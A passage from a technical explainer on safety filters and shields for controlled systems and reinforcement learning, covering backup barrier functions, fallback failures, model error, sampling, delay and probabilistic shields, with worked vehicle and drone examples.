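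If the model is slightly wrong, the system doesn't land exactly in s₁, and the shifted plan may fail. The 2018 filter tightens the constraints along the plan to allow for a bounded error. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a softened version of the search that always has a solution and steers the system back towards states where the original filter works.

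### Backup control barrier functions

Model predictive shielding either executes the proposal or discards it. A backup control barrier function also allows actions in between. Let φₜ(s) be the state that the backup policy reaches from s after time t, let ℓ be the safety margin, and let b be a function that is non-negative exactly in the terminal set. The barrier is the smallest margin along the backup run:

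B(s) = min{ min over 0 ≤ t ≤ T of ℓ(φₜ(s)), b(φ_T(s)) }

Under full braking, the gap is smallest once the vehicle has stopped, so the first term is d − v²/10 as long as T is long enough to cover the whole stop. The simulation therefore gives the same barrier as the earlier braking formula.

The filter selects the action closest to the proposed one, subject to the constraint that no margin along the backup run falls too quickly. The backup policy's action always meets this constraint, because following it leaves the rest of the simulated run unchanged, so the margins don't fall. The condition at the end of the run also holds, because the backup policy keeps the system in the terminal set, given a suitable α. The filter therefore always has a solution within the actuator limits, unlike the barrier based on assumed braking of 8 m/s².

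The resulting safe set can still be small if the backup policy is poor. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, train that policy instead of designing it by hand. They use a certified linear controller inside a small terminal set around an equilibrium, and a learned policy outside it to reach that set. In training, a run that arrives safely after n steps scores βⁿ, with β < 1, and any other run scores zero, so the policy learns to arrive safely and quickly. The learned policy doesn't need to be certified, because the safe set excludes any state from which its simulated run fails. They then train the task policy with the filter as its last layer.

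They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane and on a simulated drone that flew a vertical loop below a ceiling. In both tasks the reference path deliberately left the safe set, so no safe method could follow it exactly. Each figure covers ten trained policies with 1,000 episodes each:

| Method | Lane: safe episodes | Lane: sideways error (m) | Drone: safe episodes | Drone: position error (m) |
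|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit barrier function | 100% | 1.75 | 100% | 3.71 |
| Model predictive shielding | 97.8% | 0.68 | 100% | 1.99 |
| Backup barrier, hand-designed policy | 100% | 0.97 | 100% | 1.34 |
| Backup barrier, learned policy | 100% | 0.53 | 100% | 0.59 |

The learned backup policy could recover from 84% of the relevant drone states, compared with 60% for the hand-designed one. Near the ceiling, the shares were 69.3% and 35.5%. Violations occurred under model predictive shielding even though the induction rules them out if the dynamics are exact and the start is recoverable, so at least one premise must have failed in that implementation. As an explanation, Yun and colleagues mention only that control was sampled.

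The task policy is not safe without its filter. No drone episode was safe when the filter was removed after training. Adding the filter only after training made every episode safe, but tracking was 41–45% worse.

To test how the method scales, they added two walls as obstacles alongside the ceiling. The filter checks each safety limit at 101 points along the backup run, so the number of inequalities rose from 110 to 312. Training time for the task policy rose from 12.75 to 14.38 hours, and the time per decision rose from 0.62 to 0.82 milliseconds. The computation needed to simulate the run and its sensitivities grows with the cube of the number of state variables, much more slowly than the exponential growth of a grid. Still, the largest system had ten state variables, the guarantee requires known deterministic dynamics, and they did not test the method on hardware.

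### How a fallback fails

Designers often choose "stop" as the fallback because a stationary robot is usually safe, but a car that stops in a motorway lane is not. A driver at 30 m/s who takes a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 120 m to stop, so he will hit a car that has stopped in his lane 100 m beyond a bend. An aeroplane can't stop in flight, so it needs a different fallback. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), the fallback in Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground, is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre. The aircraft must keep flying afterwards, and circling is safe only while the fuel lasts, so the state used to define a terminal set for flight should include fuel.

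Stopping can fail as a fallback even for a slow robot in a simulator. In *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) used a task in which a robot had to press the correct one of several buttons. A button could turn from correct to incorrect at the moment of contact, so even a stationary robot could violate the rule against pressing incorrect buttons. They left this rule out of their shield, and the shielded agents continued to press wrong buttons.

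The terminal set may also be missing or wrong. The planner that looked only five steps ahead had no terminal set, so it accepted a 35 m gap at 20 m/s. Suppose a designer instead lets plans end at any speed up to 2 m/s, treating that as stopped. A plan that ends 0.1 m from the wall at 1.5 m/s passes the check, although the vehicle needs 0.225 m to stop and would hit the wall at 1.1 m/s.

A correct plan can also fail if the filter checks it from an outdated state. In the accepted example, the vehicle had 1.15 m to spare. If the distance measurement is 0.1 seconds old, the vehicle is actually 43 m from the wall, and after the step at −3 it has 0.85 m less than it needs to stop. It hits the wall at 2.9 m/s even though it follows the stored plan. The filter should first predict the state at the moment when the action will begin, and check the plan from there.

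A late switch does more damage. Suppose the filter rejects the second proposal of −3 but takes half a second to switch to the stored plan, while the motor continues at −3. The vehicle then starts braking 26.5 m from the wall at 17 m/s and hits it at 4.9 m/s. A safer design starts the next stored action on time by default, unless the filter has already approved a replacement. A slow computation then causes unnecessary braking rather than a crash. The component that holds the plan must keep running when the main computer hangs.

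The fallback may also depend on the part that has failed. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a Simplex architecture in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. Suppose the vehicle's sensors freeze at 45 m and 20 m/s while the policy keeps proposing an acceleration of −3 m/s². The filter accepts it at every step, and the vehicle hits the wall at 11.4 m/s. The stored braking plan needs no sensors and would have stopped the vehicle, but at each step the filter replaced that plan with a new one based on the frozen reading. Comparing each measurement with the prediction reveals the fault after one step, when the gap should be 35.375 m but the sensor still reports 45 m. Full braking can still stop the vehicle before the wall at that point. A fallback that steers around obstacles would need a second, independent sensor.

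### Safe but stuck

A fallback can work perfectly and still prevent the system from finishing its task. In *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot in a corridor with a side pocket. An obstacle as wide as the corridor repeatedly passed through at 3 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. The backup policy drove the robot into the pocket, or kept it at the goal if it was already there.

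The robot never reached the goal with either model predictive shielding or a backup barrier function. To get there, it had to cross a stretch from which it could no longer return to the pocket before the obstacle came, although it could still reach the goal in time. Both filters evaluate safety by checking whether the robot can retreat immediately or almost immediately, so they turned it back each time.

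A third method, gatekeeper, simulates following the policy for different lengths of time, here up to 10 seconds, before switching to the backup. It accepts the policy's action if any of these runs is safe. Model predictive shielding is the special case that only tries switching after one step. With gatekeeper, the robot hid in the pocket once and then drove to the goal. The policy's action passed unchanged in 87.5% of steps, compared with 55.3% under model predictive shielding and 28.8% under the backup barrier. These are averages over only five runs, but the explanation doesn't depend on the exact percentages.

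This gain weakens the fallback, because switching immediately to the backup policy is unsafe between the pocket and the goal. Safety there depends on the task policy acting as the simulation predicted, but a learned policy may act randomly or change during training. To keep the guarantee, the filter would have to store the predicted actions and execute them without querying the policy again.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, address the same problem by choosing a better safe action. Dyna-Q is a learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, partly from real experience and partly from experience simulated with a model. Their shield works as follows:

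1. It checks whether the learned policy stays safe for the next N steps. If so, the policy acts.
2. Otherwise, it copies the learned values for all states within reach.
3. It updates this copy with simulated steps in which a fallback replaces every unsafe action, so the values reflect what the shield will do.
4. It picks an action from the updated copy, usually the best and occasionally a random one.
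5. It checks this action once more and replaces it with the fallback if it is unsafe.

The safety theorem depends only on the last step. The theorem assumes that someone has supplied a correct safety controller and that the agent starts in a state where this controller has a safe action. The simulated steps affect only performance.

The tests used small grids that changed after training. In the first, new obstacles blocked the learned path, and the unshielded agent collided with them. A simple shield with "stop" as its fallback prevented the collision, but the agent then stood still forever. With the predictive shield at N = 0, the agent got stuck in a loop. At N = 1, it reached the goal on a path about 6% longer than the shortest. At N = 2, the path was about 5% longer than the shortest, but the computing time per step rose from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. Both times are too slow for a vehicle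 that decides twice a second.

In the second grid, a gate stayed closed until the third time step. "Stop" did best because the agent waited at the gate and then went straight through, while the predictive shield took a path about 6% longer. Jin and colleagues note that going around would be better if the gate opened at the seventh step or later. They show that their method finds the best safe path only if nothing moves, the model is complete and the horizon covers all reachable states.

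### Reducing the number of interventions

Frequent emergency braking is unpleasant for people and hard on machinery, even when the system still makes progress. Thumm and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 with a shield that updates several times during each of the agent's actions. At each update, the shield joins one intended step to a failsafe trajectory that ends in a standstill, then checks the combined trajectory against every position the obstacles could occupy. If the check fails, the robot follows the last failsafe trajectory that passed.

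To trigger the failsafe less often, they also check the agent's whole action in advance, together with the failsafe trajectory that would follow it. If that check fails, they either try random actions until one passes or move the target to a nearby point that the robot can reach safely. If neither works, the robot executes a neutral action such as zero. The advance check and the replacement actions don't have to be reliable, because the shield keeps checking while the robot moves.

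In a simulated task with a six-joint robot arm near a person, the shield alone intervened in 2.5% of steps. Each addition reduced this to about 0.25%, with no loss of performance for random replacement and a slight loss for the moved target. In a set of navigation tasks, random replacement helped less because it often found no safe action. The penalty for interventions was hard to tune. In one task, a penalty of 0.01 changed nothing, while 0.1 made the agent avoid interventions but do worse at the task.

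The navigation results also depend on information that a real robot wouldn't have. The agent sensed obstacles with simulated lidar, in which one obstacle can hide another. Accounting for hidden obstacles would have made the shield more restrictive, so Thumm and colleagues gave the shield the exact position of every obstacle.

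## Allowing for model error, imperfect sensing and delay

A stored braking plan can fail if the model used to check it is wrong. For example, if wet brakes deliver 80% of the deceleration the filter commands, full braking gives 4 m/s² instead of 5. When the vehicle is 45 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, the filter calculates that full braking will stop it 5 m before the wall. But the vehicle needs 20²/8 = 50 m to stop, so it hits the wall at √(20² − 2 × 4 × 45) = √40, or about 6.3 m/s. If the filter first allows −2.42 m/s², the gentlest braking admissible there under its model, the vehicle hits the wall at about 9 m/s.

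### A model that contains the real system

A conformant model's set of predicted next states always contains the real one, so such a model would have allowed for wet brakes. Krasowski and colleagues require this set to cover both the randomness in the system and the designer's ignorance of it. They consider provably safe reinforcement learning inapplicable where no such model exists.

Schoellig and colleagues write the next state as f(s, a, w), where w includes both model errors and outside disturbances. In the robust setting, the designer knows only that w lies in a bounded set W. For the vehicle, w can be the share of the commanded braking that the brakes deliver, with W running from 0.8 to 1, a range that covers dry and wet brakes but not ice. Unbounded noise, such as Gaussian noise, needs a probabilistic guarantee instead.

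One step recorded outside the predicted set during a test drive disproves conformance, but test drives can't prove it. Bounds estimated from data usually hold only with some probability, and they can become outdated as the brakes wear.

### One action for every disturbance

The filter must choose an action before w is known, so the same action must keep the system in the safe set for every w in W. Control theorists call this robust invariance. Suppose a drone has to hover in a doorway with 1 m of free width, and a gust can move it up to 0.6 m to either side in one step. If the gust were measured in advance, the drone could cancel it. Without that measurement, the drone's possible positions after any action span 1.2 m, so no action is certain to keep it in the doorway.

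For the vehicle with uncertain brakes, the robust safe set is d ≥ v²/8, the cautious rule from earlier. At 55 m and 20 m/s, the next state lies in this set only if the vehicle actually decelerates by at least 1.95 m/s². A command of −1.95 m/s² achieves this with dry brakes, but wet brakes require a command of −2.44 m/s², so the filter must require that. If the brakes were known to be dry, the filter could have allowed some throttle.

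The dangerous value of w depends on the constraint. The rule that protects the car with the trailer forbids braking harder than 2 m/s², so here the designer has to assume dry brakes, because those brake hardest. At 55 m the two requirements can no longer both be met, although they could be when the designer trusted the brakes.

Designers often handle disturbances by adding a margin. They replace h(s, a) ≤ 0 with h(s, a) + m ≤ 0, where m is the largest amount by which the disturbance can raise h. The margin has to grow over a plan of several steps because errors add up. After 1 second of full braking, wet brakes leave the vehicle 0.5 m closer to the wall than the dry-brake plan predicted. After 2 seconds the difference is 2 m, and after 4 seconds it is 8 m. By then the vehicle should have stopped, but it is still moving at 4 m/s and needs another 2 m to stop.

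### Margins that leave no action

Suppose that the gap sensor can also be wrong by 1 m, and that every command takes effect 0.2 seconds late, while the vehicle continues at constant speed. At 20 m/s the delay costs 4 m, so the required gap rises from 40 m to 50 + 1 + 4 = 55 m. The table shows what happens to the admissible commands at 20 m/s when the sensor reads 52 m and the designer adds the allowances one by one:

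| Errors allowed for | Required gap (m) | Admissible commands (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | −5 to 0.93 |
| Wet brakes | 50 | −5 to −3.96 |
| Wet brakes, sensor error | 51 | −5 to −4.48 |
| Wet brakes, sensor error, delay | 55 | none |

Each allowance is reasonable, but together they leave no action that the filter can certify as safe. The vehicle may still be able to stop, and would have 8 m to spare with dry brakes and a correct sensor. Full braking remains the best action. The designer has to enforce the larger gap from the start, so that the vehicle never reaches 52 m at this speed. Adding the worst cases also assumes that they can all happen together. If two of them can't, a joint bound on the errors is tighter than the sum.

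Margins can also rule out every state. Suppose the vehicle must park within 1.5 m of the wall so that workers can unload it. With a sensor error of up to 1 m, the reading must be at least 1 m to rule out contact and at most 0.5 m to guarantee that the vehicle is close enough. No reading satisfies both, so the designer needs a better sensor or a looser requirement.

The obstacle course in *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) shows how little room there can be for a safety margin. A real drone flew among nine cylinders, and the filter added this margin around each one. The passages on either side of the first cylinder were about 0.8 m wide, so a margin of slightly more than 0.4 m would have closed both.

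### Between the checks

Most filters hold an action until the next check, and the system can satisfy a constraint at both checks but break it in between. Suppose a drone is 10 cm from a wall, approaching it at 1 m/s, and accelerates away from it at 4 m/s² for half a second. Halfway through, its calculated position is 2.5 cm inside the wall, but at the next check it is again 10 cm from the wall, moving away at 1 m/s.

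Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, worked out what margin makes a held action safe throughout. In the notation used here, with T the time between checks and γ between 0 and 1, one of their conditions is

Ḃ(s, a) ≥ −(γ/T)B(s) + ½Tη,

where η is the fastest rate at which Ḃ itself can fall, or zero if it can't fall. Let B₀ and Ḃ₀ be the values at the check. After a time τ ≤ T,

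B ≥ B₀ + τḂ₀ − ½ητ² ≥ (1 − γτ/T)B₀ + ½ητ(T − τ).

If B₀ is non-negative, both terms on the right are too, so the system stays in the safe set between checks as well as at them. Breeden and colleagues also prove that this margin is at most half as large as the one they get by bounding how far the state can move.

For the vehicle with dry brakes, B = d − v²/10 and η = 4.8, the value at full throttle. With γ = 1 and a check every half second, the condition at 45 m and 20 m/s is a ≤ −2.8. The exact check on the next state gave a limit of −2.42, so the margin requires slightly harder braking. It also shrinks the usable safe set, because full braking satisfies the condition only when B is at least 0.6 m. This threshold is proportional to T², so checking ten times as often would reduce it to 6 mm.

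The theorem applies as long as the filter finds, at every check, an action that satisfies the condition, but it doesn't guarantee that such an action exists. At 56.6 m and 20 m/s, the condition allows full throttle, which leads to a state where B is exactly zero. In that state, even full braking fails the condition, although it would still stop the vehicle in time, so the filter needs full braking as a fallback.

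*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) instead adds a margin to a condition on the state predicted for the next check. The margin must be at least as large as the greatest possible change in the barrier over one period. This method also covers the time between checks, and the designer doesn't need to know how many derivatives separate the barrier from the action.

A designer can also accept small violations of the certified safe set. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that if the state changes little enough while an action is held, the system stays within a slightly enlarged version of that set. If the designer certifies a set smaller than the one the system must stay in, the enlarged version can still fit inside the required set.

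### A filter that stops filtering

Brunke, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations of Continuous-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, showed on hardware how sampling can combine with a poorly chosen barrier. Their filter was supposed to keep a 33-gram drone from hitting the floor. With z the height in metres and v the vertical speed in metres per second, the barrier was

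B = 1 − 1.31(z − 1.125)² − 4v².

The safe set is an ellipse whose lowest point is a hover at about 25 cm. The barrier function B changes at the rate Ḃ = −2.62(z − 1.125)v − 8va, where a is the vertical acceleration. Both terms are zero when v = 0, so the barrier condition holds for any acceleration and allows a drone hovering at the lowest point of the safe set to accelerate downwards. A filter running in continuous time would react as soon as the drone moved, but a sampled filter can't react until the next check.

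The correction can then be very large at low speed, because the action's effect on Ḃ is proportional to v. For example, if the gain is 1 and a descending drone has just left the safe set, with B = −0.02, the condition requires an upward acceleration of 0.3 m/s² when the drone is sinking at 10 cm/s, but 2.8 m/s² at 1 mm/s.

In the experiment, the drone started from a hover at 1.25 m, and the policy reduced thrust by 5% of the drone's weight. The filter updated every 0.167 seconds. When the drone's vertical speed approached zero, the change in thrust began to jump between −14% and +37% of the weight, and the drone left the safe set. Brunke and colleagues also simulated the drone with an update every millisecond, and it still left the safe set. In that simulation, the policy constantly proposed an input of −0.1, but the filter's output swung between −3.20 and 2.04.

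They tried three remedies on the real drone:

- A penalty pulled the filter towards a hover command when the action had little influence on the barrier. The thrust change during the remaining jitter stayed between −0.16% and +2% of the weight, and the drone stayed in the safe set.
- A rotated ellipse moved the states where the filter is inactive to places where the policy was harmless. The drone reached a steady hover without jitter.
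- Five straight-line constraints replaced the ellipse with a smaller set. The drone briefly left the smaller set but stayed in the original one.

Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig (2024), in *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions*, explain why the problem is common. When a single smooth barrier describes a closed and bounded safe set, and the action pushes the state in fixed directions, the filter is inactive somewhere on every level curve of the barrier. They instead use two barriers, chosen so that in every state at least one of them restricts the action.

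They also derive how often such a filter must update. The longest allowed interval between updates increases with how much the designer shrinks the safe set. It decreases as the system moves faster or the filtered action reacts more sharply to small changes in the state. In a simulation with 10,000 updates per second, the two barriers needed to shrink by 0.0002 and 0.0007, and the system stayed safe. The single barrier jittered so sharply that no amount of shrinking met the theorem's conditions, and without shrinking it violated the constraint.

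At 100 updates per second, the margins required by the theorem left the optimisation problem with no solution. With the margins removed, the two barriers worked about as well as before, but the guarantee no longer held. The two-barrier filter also kept a real drone in its safe set at 60 updates per second, while the single barrier failed. These flights support using two barriers, but the paper doesn't show that 60 updates per second satisfies its bound.

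### Acting on an uncertain state

Sensor readings usually leave several states possible. Let C be the set of states consistent with all the readings so far. The filter may choose only an action that is admissible in every state in C, because any of them could be the real one. Suppose a small aircraft is flying towards a tree and has to pass it on the left or the right. A cable hangs on one side, but the readings don't show which. Passing on either side is safe in only one of the two possible states, so no action is safe in both.

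The filter also updates the set C at each step. It predicts every state that could follow from those in C, then discards the predicted states that are inconsistent with the new reading. Suppose the gap sensor reads 45 m, so the gap is between 44 and 46 m, and the speed is known to be 20 m/s. After half a second with a command of −3, and with brakes that may be wet, the gap must be between 34.3 and 36.4 m. If the sensor then reads 36 m, the reading alone puts the gap between 35 and 37 m, and combining it with the prediction narrows the range to 35 to 36.4 m.

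The induction requires that some action be safe for every state in C now and that, whatever the next reading is, some action be safe for every state that remains possible. Checking this exactly takes a lot of computation, because a system with 20 states has more than a million possible sets C. Krasowski and colleagues leave partial observability aside and refer to methods such as particle filtering, which represents the possible states by a finite sample. That sample can miss the real state, so particle filtering alone doesn't support a guarantee for every possible state.

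*Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (Singletary, Chen and Ames, 2020) applies a backup barrier function to the whole set of states that the system could reach before the next check, enlarged by the error in the state estimate. Near the boundary of the safe set, there may be no action that satisfies the barrier condition for all these states, and the system then follows its backup controller.

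The method simulates one run and surrounds it with a fixed error region, because simulating a whole set is difficult. This works if two runs with the same actions never move further apart. The braking vehicle doesn't have this property, because a speed error of 0.5 m/s adds 0.25 m to the position error every half second. The Segway used to test the method doesn't have it either, so its controller includes an added feedback term to create it.

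States can also be invisible because they are out of range. According to Derajić, whether a robot can continue safely depends partly on its sensing horizon. If the vehicle can see only 30 m ahead, the filter has to treat the edge of its view as a wall. With wet brakes, the 0.2-second delay, the 1 m sensor error and a half-second hold, the vehicle can cruise at no more than about 12.7 m/s.

### Delay

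The 55 m requirement was calculated for a vehicle that keeps its speed during the delay. If the vehicle is still carrying out a full-throttle command, it travels 4.06 m in those 0.2 seconds and reaches 20.6 m/s. It then needs another 53 m to stop with wet brakes. Adding the sensor error brings the required gap to 58.1 m, so a filter that enforces 55 m can approve a state from which the vehicle can't stop in time. If the vehicle is already braking fully, 51 m is enough.

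When the filter predicts the state in which a new action will begin, it has to account for commands it has sent that haven't yet taken effect. It also has to carry any uncertainty in the measurement or the brakes through the prediction.

Singletary and colleagues note that engineers can usually identify a system's delay fairly easily, and that guarding against every delay in a range restricts the system more than using the known value. If the delay varies, the filter has to check the whole range. The longest delay is the worst case when braking in a straight line, but when swerving between two obstacles, acting too early can be just as dangerous as acting too late.

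Computing time is part of the delay. Mestres and colleagues warn that a solver may miss its update deadline or run into numerical errors. Their formula divides the states into regions, each with a fixed expression for the filtered action, and the filter calls the solver only when the state enters a new region. This reduces the average computing time, but the delay allowance must still cover the slowest update, which may include a call to the solver.

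### How these failures show

The vehicle with wet brakes illustrates two of the signs. It brakes fully from 45 m, and at each step the filter, which assumes dry brakes, predicts the next state from the last measured one:

| Time (s) | Predicted gap and speed | Real gap and speed | d − v²/10 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 45 m, 20 m/s | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 35.625 m, 17.5 m/s | 35.5 m, 18 m/s | 3.1 |
| 1.0 | 27.125 m, 15.5 m/s | 27 m, 16 m/s | 1.4 |
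| 1.5 | 19.625 m, 13.5 m/s | 19.5 m, 14 m/s | −0.1 |

After 1.5 seconds, the vehicle is outside the set the filter was supposed to keep it in, although the filter approved every action correctly under its model. A constraint value that becomes positive without a filter error indicates a false assumption.

The residual, the difference between prediction and measurement, reveals the fault earlier. After the first step, the speed is off by 0.5 m/s, which a good speedometer would detect. The gap is off by only 0.125 m per step, far less than the 1 m sensor error. Even if the monitor compares the gap with a prediction made at the start of braking, the fault can go undetected for 2 seconds, by which time the vehicle is 13 m from the wall at 12 m/s. The monitor should therefore track the variable whose residual is largest relative to its sensor error.

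Checking residuals during this run could not have saved the vehicle, because at 45 m it was already too close for its wet brakes. Light braking earlier in the drive would have revealed the problem in time, since a command of −2 m/s² that produces only −1.6 m/s² leaves the measured speed 0.2 m/s above the predicted speed after half a second. Once a residual exceeds the assumed bound, the safety proof no longer applies, so the filter has to switch to a model that allows for larger errors or to a more cautious fallback.

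Rapid switching between correcting and not correcting near the boundary suggests a problem with sampling or with the barrier, as in the drone experiments. The designer can test for a barrier problem by calculating how strongly the action influences the barrier in the states where the switching occurs. If the influence is close to zero, the designer should change the barrier. Otherwise, the more likely cause is delay or sensor noise that moves the estimate back and forth across the boundary.

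## What can be guaranteed when outcomes are random

Robust filters can guarantee safety only when disturbances are bounded. Gaussian noise, a common model of gusts and sensor errors, allows disturbances of any size, although very large ones are unlikely. Under such noise, a filter can at best limit the probability that the system leaves the safe set within a stated time.

### Small risks that never stop

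Suppose the drone in the 1 m doorway faces Gaussian gusts instead of bounded ones. Every half second, a gust shifts it sideways by a random distance with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and the filter always steers it back towards the middle, which is the safest place to aim. A gust carries the drone out of the doorway only if it exceeds five standard deviations, which happens about once in 1.7 million steps. The drone still has a 50% chance of hitting the frame within a week and a 95% chance within a month.

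If the system has a probability of at least p > 0 of leaving the safe set at each step, whatever the filter does, the probability that it stays inside for n steps is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This bound tends to zero as n grows, so the system eventually leaves with probability one.

This holds only if the risk at each step stays above some fixed p. A vehicle that parks after a minute stops taking risks. If the risk is 1% at the first step and halves at every later step, the total risk never exceeds 2%.

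### A claim of certainty that fails

In continuous time there are no separate steps, and certainty is sometimes possible. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) claimed that if the expected rate of change of a barrier function B is always at least −B, a system that starts in the safe set stays there forever with probability one. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) gave a counterexample and explained why the proof is flawed.

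A system with one state variable is enough to show the problem. Let x have to stay above zero, take B = x, and let

dx = −x dt + 0.5 dW,

where dW is the random noise that arrives during the short time dt. The expected rate of change is exactly −B, so the condition holds everywhere. Without noise, x would shrink towards zero and never reach it. With noise and a start at x = 1, the probability that x has already crossed zero is 26% after one unit of time, 70% after two and 89% after three.

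The condition fails because it restricts only the average motion. Over a short time Δt, the average motion changes x by an amount proportional to Δt, while the noise changes it by a much larger amount, proportional to √Δt. If the noise stays equally strong close to the boundary, no push of limited strength can reliably overcome it there.

So and colleagues also proved that a different kind, the reciprocal barrier function, does keep the system safe with probability one. It grows without limit as the state approaches the boundary. This guarantee usually requires strong actuators. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) notes that the control inputs need to be unbounded at the boundary, and brakes limited to 5 m/s² can't provide that. Nishimura and Hoshino's *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation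 of Probability* (2022) instead proposes a barrier function that gives a probability of staying in the safe set.

### Risk per step and risk per run

A limit on the probability of failure means little without a stated time period. If each of 1,000 independent steps has a 0.1% risk of failure, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A vehicle that makes two decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in less than nine minutes.

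By Boole's inequality (also called the union bound), a limit of 0.001% on the risk of failure per step keeps the risk over a 1,000-step run within 1%, even if the failures are not independent. If they are independent, the exact limit is 0.001005%, so the simpler calculation gives a limit that is only slightly stricter. For an eight-hour day of 57,600 steps, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.000017% per step.

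A limit per episode adds up in the same way. If an agent trains for 10,000 episodes with a 1% limit on the chance of failure in each, its designer should expect up to about 100 failures.

### Shields that limit risk locally

Many shields for random environments limit the risk of each action separately. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents TempestPy, a software library that adds such shields to standard reinforcement learning programs. TempestPy defines an action's risk as the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and *then acts as safely as possible*. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a chosen threshold.

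The agent doesn't have to act as safely as possible afterwards. Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut along an icy ledge, with a 1% chance of falling, or a longer route with no risk. A 1% threshold allows the shortcut every time, because the robot could always take the longer route from then on. If it takes the shortcut 100 times, the probability of a fall is 63%.

Pranger and Könighofer write that the shield provably enforces the threshold. This holds for each action under their definition of risk, but it doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. In states where no action meets the threshold, the library falls back to the least risky ones, so even the per-action limit can fail there. They tested thresholds of 1% and 0.1% in a grid world where the agent could slip into lava. The shielded agents learned quickly and had few accidents, while the unshielded agent kept having them throughout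 training.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a similar shield and acknowledges that the shield ignores the risk accumulated before the current state. Ignoring that risk keeps the computation manageable.

An example from *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* shows why no threshold can repair such a shield. The agent passes through three states. In each of the first two, it can choose a safe action or a risky one with a 10% chance of failure. In the last state, a 10% risk is unavoidable. The total risk depends on the number of risky actions:

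- none: 10%
- one: 10% + 90% × 10% = 19%
- two: 10% + 90% × 19% = 27.1%

With a limit of 20%, the agent may take one risky action but not both. (The paper's introduction gives the limit as 10%, but with these numbers that limit would rule out even one.) A local shield compares each action with the safest alternative in the same state. In both states, the risky action raises the future risk from 10% to 19%, so the shield either allows both, which breaks the limit, or blocks both, which is stricter than necessary. The shield can allow exactly one only if it keeps a record of what the agent did before.

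### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Memory alone doesn't solve the problem. The paper defines two properties a good shield should have. A shield is *safe* if every policy that runs under it respects the probability limit, and *permissive* if it leaves every policy that already respects the limit unchanged. A classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, however, the paper proves that there is an environment in which no shield has both.

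Suppose a coin toss sends the agent left or right. On either side, it can choose a safe action or a fatal one, which always causes failure. The probability of failure must not exceed 50%. A policy that chooses the fatal action on only one side, whether left or right, fails half the time, so it respects the limit. A policy that chooses it on both sides always fails.

Suppose some shield is both safe and permissive. If the coin sends the agent left and the policy proposes the fatal action, the shield must allow it, because the policy may be the one that takes the fatal action only on the left. By the same argument, the shield must allow the fatal action on the right. It therefore leaves unchanged the policy that takes the fatal action on both sides. That policy always fails, so the shield is not safe, which contradicts the assumption.

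Adding a random step before the coin toss extends the proof to other limits. For a limit of 10%, this step can lead to immediate failure with probability 5%, to the coin toss with probability 10%, and to a safe end otherwise. The total risk is then 10% if one side of the coin is fatal and 15% if both are.

A nonzero probability limit is difficult for a shield to enforce because the limit applies across all the runs a policy could produce, and the shield observes only one. A limit of zero avoids this difficulty because it requires every possible run to be safe on its own.

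### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

The shield can't observe what the policy would have done elsewhere. The *optimistic shield* assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible there, and the *pessimistic shield* assumes that it would have acted as dangerously as possible.

Let V_min(s) be the lowest failure probability that any policy can achieve from state s, and Q_min(s, d) the lowest achievable after the policy makes the choice d, which may be a random mixture of actions. The optimistic shield keeps a running total called the incurred risk:

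Σₖ Pr(hₖ) × [Q_min(sₖ, dₖ₊₁) − V_min(sₖ)].

Here hₖ is the history up to step k, and Pr(hₖ) is its probability. Each term is the extra risk of a choice, weighted by how likely the agent was to face it. The shield allows a choice if the total stays within the limit minus V_min at the start.

The pessimistic shield instead adds up how much safer each chosen action was than the most dangerous one available. It allows only the safest actions until this total reaches V_max minus the limit, where V_max is the highest possible failure probability at the start.

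The paper calculates this for the three-state example with a limit of 20%. Suppose the policy is equally likely to pick the risky or the safe action in the first state.

1. The lowest possible total risk after this choice is the average of 19% and 10%, which is 14.5%. The extra risk is 4.5 percentage points. The optimistic shield has 20 − 10 = 10 points available, so it allows the choice.
2. The highest possible total risk is the average of 27.1% and 19%, which is 23.05%. This is 4.05 points below the maximum of 27.1%. The pessimistic shield requires 7.1 points, so it blocks the choice.

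The pessimistic shield is safe but often blocks safe policies. The optimistic shield never changes a safe policy, but it intervenes only once no safe policy could have made the same choices. In the coin-toss example, it allows the fatal action on either side because each adds exactly 50 percentage points to the probability of failure. A policy that chooses the fatal action on both sides therefore fails every time, even with the shield on.

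A *saturated shield* is a safe shield that can't allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the coin-toss example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only on the left and another allows it only on the right. Others allow it on both sides with limited probability, such as up to 30% on the left and up to 70% on the right. No single shield is best, so the designer has to decide which safe policies to give up.

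### Building a saturated shield, and when to update it

The paper proves that saturated shields always exist but gives no algorithm that computes one directly. It approaches them step by step:

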